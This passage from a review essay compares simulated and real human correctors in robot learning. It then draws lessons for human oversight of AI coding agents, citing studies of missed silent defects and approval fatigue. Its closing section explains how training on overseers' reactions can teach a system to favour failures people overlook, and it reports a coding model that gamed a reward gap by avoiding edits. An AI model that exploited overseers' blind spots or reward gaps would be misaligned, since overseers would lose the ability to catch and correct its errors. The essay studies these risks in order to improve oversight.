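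*Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), which tests AI assistants in a simulated kitchen, found a similar fault in another field. Its simulated users resembled people in most respects but spoke to the assistant much more often. This may be because the software kept prompting them to reconsider whether to speak.

### Ranking six methods

Teegavarapu and colleagues then tested whether their simulated operator would lead researchers to the same conclusions as real people by ranking six methods by final success: Q-OIL, Q-OIL without its cloning term, Q-OIL with its bonus set to zero, HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and RLIF. The four people had supervised all six on lifting a block and moving a can. Three simulated operators then did the same. One took over according to the progress rule, one according to a rule based on single actions, and one at random at the human rate. All three made corrections with the same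 half-trained policy, so the differences between their rankings come from the timing of takeovers.

The team compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's ranks in the two lists. For six methods, this is 1 − Σd²/35. Identical rankings score 1, swapping two neighbours gives 0.94, and a complete reversal gives −1.

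The progress-based operator scored 1.0 for agreement with people, and the other two scored lower. HIL-SERL did better with random takeovers and worse with the single-action rule, which favoured HG-DAgger. The choice of simulated operator can therefore change which method appears better.

A perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. It is unlikely to be chance, since six methods can be ranked in 720 ways. But if simulation only separated the methods into the correct top, middle and bottom pairs, and ordered each pair at random, it would still score at least 0.83, and would score 1.0 one time in eight. Some of the methods are close. HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed to learn with people in the time allowed, so the order between them means little, and three of the six methods are versions of the same algorithm.

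The study also has only one human ranking, from four people, so nobody knows how closely a second group's ranking would match it. The team had tuned the progress rule on recordings of people in the same laboratory, who worked on similar simulated tasks and had the same instruction to step in when the robot made too little progress. The rule might be much worse at predicting operators who are told to let many errors pass, as in SiLRI's procedure.

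The rule also needs V\*, and so a policy that already solves the task. It can therefore be used on standard test problems but not on tasks that no robot can do yet.

A ranking also doesn't show how much results with simulated operators differ from results with real ones. Cai and colleagues tested their method, PPL, which shows the operator the car's predicted path, with a simulated operator and with people for 10,000 steps. The car succeeded in 81% of test drives after training with the simulated operator and 76% after training with people, a gap within the usual variation between runs. However, people had to control the car for about 2,900 steps and the simulated operator for only 1,800, so a test with only the simulated operator would have greatly underestimated the human work.

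Evidence from a related field is also mixed. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) trained a method on ratings of recorded behaviour and found only a small gap between simulated and human raters. It also cites a review of preference-based reinforcement learning research published from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than themselves.

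### Why a method can win in one paper and fail in another

Simulated operators often share the assumptions of the method they are used to test, as in RLIF and MILE. RLIF's original experiments also used different operators for different methods. The operator for RLIF took over based on the reference critic, while the one for HG-DAgger took over whenever the policy's action was too far from the expert's.

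The table shows the results with random takeovers instead. The simulated corrector in these runs was as skilled as the RLIF team could make it. For HG-DAgger, the random takeovers covered about 85% of the steps.

| Task | RLIF, critic-based takeovers | HG-DAgger, takeovers by distance | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger, random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot (score) | 109 | 54 | 107 | 113 |
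| Hopping robot (score) | 109 | 80 | 94 | 87 |
| Turning a pen (success) | 88% | 73% | 43% | 74% |

RLIF leads on all three tasks with the original operators but on only one with random takeovers. HG-DAgger probably does well with random takeovers because an expert who controls 85% of the steps is giving nearly complete demonstrations. RLIF can learn little from takeovers that are unrelated to the policy's mistakes.

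The amount of training also differs between papers. The simulations in the RLIF paper ran for 500 attempts. RLIF was unreliable in the MILE experiments, but in those it received only as many takeovers as MILE did in 15 attempts. Results with real people can disagree in the same way. Peng and colleagues reported 86% success for PVP after 40,000 steps of driving, while Cai and colleagues reported 46% after 10,000.

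Training time does not explain everything, however. RLIF quickly learned to insert a real peg but did not learn to lift a simulated block with the operators in the Q-OIL study. The peg operator stepped in whenever the policy seemed to be doing poorly, which may have been a stricter standard than waiting for a stall. The robots, tasks and starting data also differed, so the two results do not show which explanation is right.

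### What a shared benchmark would need

A benchmark of recorded human takeovers would let every team test against the same people. Teams could use it to compare methods that train on a fixed log, or to build and test simulated operators. Methods that learn while the robot runs would still need a final check with live people, because each recording contains an operator's reactions to one particular policy. A different learning method soon produces a different policy, and teams can't tell from the recording when the operator would have interrupted that one.

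The recordings should include every switch of control, the camera views the operator saw, the instructions the operator received, and the actions the policy proposed while the operator was in control. They should also include long stretches without a takeover, since EIL, RLIF and MILE learn from those. In simulation, the benchmark could save the robot's exact state before each takeover, so that another person could face the same problem later. *RoboRecover* (2026) offers something like this for policies that have gone off course, but its corrections come from software trained on other policies' successful recoveries, so a takeover benchmark would need to add corrections from people.

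Several laboratories should contribute recordings, using different robots and controls. A simulated operator tuned on recordings from some laboratories should then be tested on predicting takeovers in another, which is much harder than predicting held-out recordings from the same eight people. When people compare methods live, the order should vary. Peng and colleagues randomised the order of methods, tasks and control devices for each participant, so that practice would not favour whatever came last.

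The benchmark should also rank about twenty methods instead of six, none of them variants of one another. Each of two separate groups of people should supervise every method. If the two groups' rankings correlated at only 0.8, a simulated operator that perfectly matched one ranking would partly be reproducing that group's quirks.

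## What robot correctors show about human oversight of learned systems

Like robot operators, developers who use AI coding agents supervise a learned system and may supply some of its training data. They watch, approve or interrupt as the agent runs commands and changes files, and at least one company trains its agent on how developers react. If robot operators take over late, steer badly and let errors pass, developers may have similar faults. The robot evidence supports that inference much better in some respects than in others.

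### What the two jobs share

Robot operators and developers who use coding agents both watch a system that gets most things right, and neither has to step in. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% said that they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. This kind of work may be spreading. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of the coding agent Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. Wu and colleagues cite records in which experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Like robot operators, those users watch the system instead of approving its actions.

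Developers and robot operators also step in for similar reasons. In the survey, 65% of developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. The operators whom Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded likewise reacted more to stalled progress than to single bad actions, and the team points to a similar pattern in models of how parents help children. This suggests that people who supervise learners generally respond more to poor progress than to single bad actions, although the survey result may only reflect that risky commands are rarer than misunderstandings.

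Some researchers already measure takeovers of software similarly. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) covers agents that operate websites and defines an intervention as an unbroken run of steps in which the person has control. It measures how often people intervene, the ratio of human to agent steps, how far into the task the human steps occur, and whether the person hands control back. By these measures, the plug episode would have one intervention in 121 steps, 35 human steps to 86 agent steps, an average position for the human steps about 60% of the way through, and a hand-back. These measures don't assess whether the takeover was late or the correction was good.

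Robot training can show more about human oversight than the 2026 studies of developers, because researchers can record the moment of each takeover, every corrective movement and the performance of the resulting policy. The developer studies measure approvals or missed errors, but they do not track how a developer's mistakes affect the next version of the agent. However, the robot logs do not record when each error began, and researchers have recorded few people in detail.

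### The older argument about automation

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". The more an automated system does, the more its operator's skills and grasp of the situation fade, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper without new data, and some of the studies it relies on looked at people writing essays with a chatbot rather than supervising an agent.

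Robot experiments have not really tested Bainbridge's claim. The six operators in *Hidden Variables* became much faster over several weeks, but they were steering robots all the time. Someone who supervises a nearly finished policy rarely steers, and might lose the skill needed to take over.

A related problem is complacency, in which people rely on automation so much that they check it too little. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe an early flight-simulator experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. Participants caught more than 70% of system faults when they monitored by hand. They caught far fewer when automation did the monitoring and they also had to steer and manage fuel. The drop disappeared when supervising the automation was their only task.

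Complacency differs from the vigilance decrement, which can affect people who have nothing else to do. Most robot operators watch one robot and nothing else, while developers often do other work as a coding agent runs. Complacency may therefore be a bigger problem in software than most robot studies suggest. The closest robot experiment is the ThriftyDAgger study, in which people struggled to watch three robots at once.

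### What developers catch and what they miss

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted errors in a coding agent's code and observed how people responded. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with the agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed checks that the participant had to run, and a comment explained the fault. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but had a silent defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

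Participants readily spotted the visible failures. Although most looked for problems, they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the team had results. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked something that the task's requirements made risky | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
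| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check. The biggest drop-off was between checking something and checking the right thing. For example, one program left out refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example did not expose this, but testing a charge with an equal refund did.

In 34 of the 43 failed silent-defect tasks with a rating, participants rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so their confidence gave little warning of failure. Self-rated beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. With only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, this modestly supports Bainbridge's point that an overseer needs to be able to do the job.

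A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is only tentative evidence. The agent also failed in four tasks out of six, which is closer to a robot in its first hour of training than to one that is nearly trained. Success rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results, so feedback or practice probably helped.

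A much larger experiment found that people caught even less. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on 1,053 paid testers who used a coding agent that asked permission before acting. Once per session, the researchers replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

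Anthropic published these figures to support a feature that replaces most human approvals with an automated check. The testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing to lose, and those who had answered 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Real users might do better, though they also approve 97% of permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans that the agent shows them before it starts, so the form of the question seems to matter. A plan shows what the agent is about to do, much like the preview of a robot's movements that Jiang and colleagues gave their operators.

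Approval habits also change over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews from 2025 by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell.

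This could reflect declining care or better code, which would earn more approvals and need fewer comments. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the year. The same ambiguity arises when takeovers of a learning robot become rarer, and in both cases a test with a frozen agent would resolve it.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not always review its actions carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved some kind of action, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file, without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without a close look (70%) than those who did not (43%). The answers are self-reported,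 and heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, although the gap remained after the team adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A plug scraping against a plate is easy to see, and the whole episode lasts 12 seconds, whereas a silent defect in a program may not show for months. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that visibility makes a large difference, so robot studies may understate how much software overseers miss.

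A robot keeps moving while the operator hesitates, but finished code waits for the reviewer. Participants who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who did not. The robot findings about reaction times and delayed video are of little use in judging reviews of finished code, but are more relevant to developers who interrupt an agent while it runs.

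Operators also correct by steering the robot with their hands, which causes the adaptation stage, sudden jumps of the robot's fingers and nausea from headsets. A developer who types a correction has none of these problems, but one who only clicks "reject" teaches the agent less than an operator teaches a robot. The correction in the plug episode contains 35 actions that the robot could copy, while a rejection contains none and doesn't show how much was wrong. After 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Let the Agent Do It?* that tools let people distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach.

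The most important difference may be the task reward. A camera can usually show whether a plug is in its socket, so a robot's critic can learn that an operator's correction was bad. Software has automated tests, but they cover only what somebody thought to test, and the silent defects passed their tests. The best available judge of whether a program does what its user wanted is often the developer whose mistakes are in question. Developers may therefore share many of the operators' weaknesses but lack the remedy that works best for robots.

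### A system learns its overseer's blind spots

Some robots learn to predict when a person will stop them. Luo and colleagues, who proposed RLIF, describe an earlier navigation system that learned to predict where a user would halt the robot and then avoided those situations. This is useful if the user is a good judge, but it doesn't teach the robot to avoid errors the user overlooks.

Robot experiments support part of this. The simulated spacecraft never landed, and RLIF did worse when the simulated operator judged badly, which shows that learning to avoid stops is limited by the information in those stops. The experiments do not show that a policy shifts towards the errors a person overlooks, because nobody sorted the remaining errors by whether the operator would have noticed them. That part is an inference from how the training works.

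An example with invented failure rates shows why it is plausible. Suppose a coding agent can do a job in two ways. The first fails in 20% of jobs, and the developer notices 95% of those failures. The second fails silently in 50% of jobs, and the developer notices 28% of those failures, the share that participants noticed and fixed in the first round of the Python experiment.

| | Visible failures | Silent failures |
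|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100 jobs | 20 | 50 |
| Failures the developer notices | 19 | 14 |
| Failures found by checking a random quarter of jobs thoroughly | 5 | 12.5 |
| Total penalties | 24 | 26.5 |

If each noticed failure brings a penalty of one, training favours the second way, even though it fails 2.5 times as often as the first. Thoroughly checking a random quarter of the jobs and adding a further penalty for each failure found is just enough to reverse that preference.

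Approvals are an equally poor guide. If 1% of an agent's commands are dangerous, and people approve 86.4% of those, as Anthropic's testers did, and 97% of the rest, then an approved command has about a 0.9% chance of being dangerous, barely below the original 1%. A rejected command has only about a 4% chance. An algorithm that treated approved commands as good examples, as EIL treats most steps without a takeover, would learn very little about which commands are dangerous. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, since they may come from fatigue, habit or time pressure. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

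A coding model has already behaved something like the spacecraft that never lands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. At one point Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The number of edits fell until the team noticed and changed the reward. The cause was a gap in the reward formula, so this is evidence that training exploits such gaps, but not that it exploits lapses in people's attention.

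Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are less forgiving than a benchmark, so their complaints reveal attempts to game the reward. That is reasonable for failures users can see, but less reassuring for silent ones, which most participants in the Python experiment passed on with confidence. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train on the approvals of tired people, agents may learn to produce confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which would make the next round of approvals even less careful. They present this loop as a possibility and do not report an agent in which it has happened.

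Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to find out what overseers miss. In principle, the results could be used to correct the training signal. If tests showed that developers notice 28% of silent failures and 95% of visible ones, dividing the penalties in the example by those rates would give the true numbers of failures, 14 / 0.28 = 50 and 19 / 0.95 = 20. This works only while the rates hold steady. If a tired developer noticed only 10% of silent failures, the same correction would estimate 18 of them instead of 50, and the worse way of doing the job would again look like the better one.
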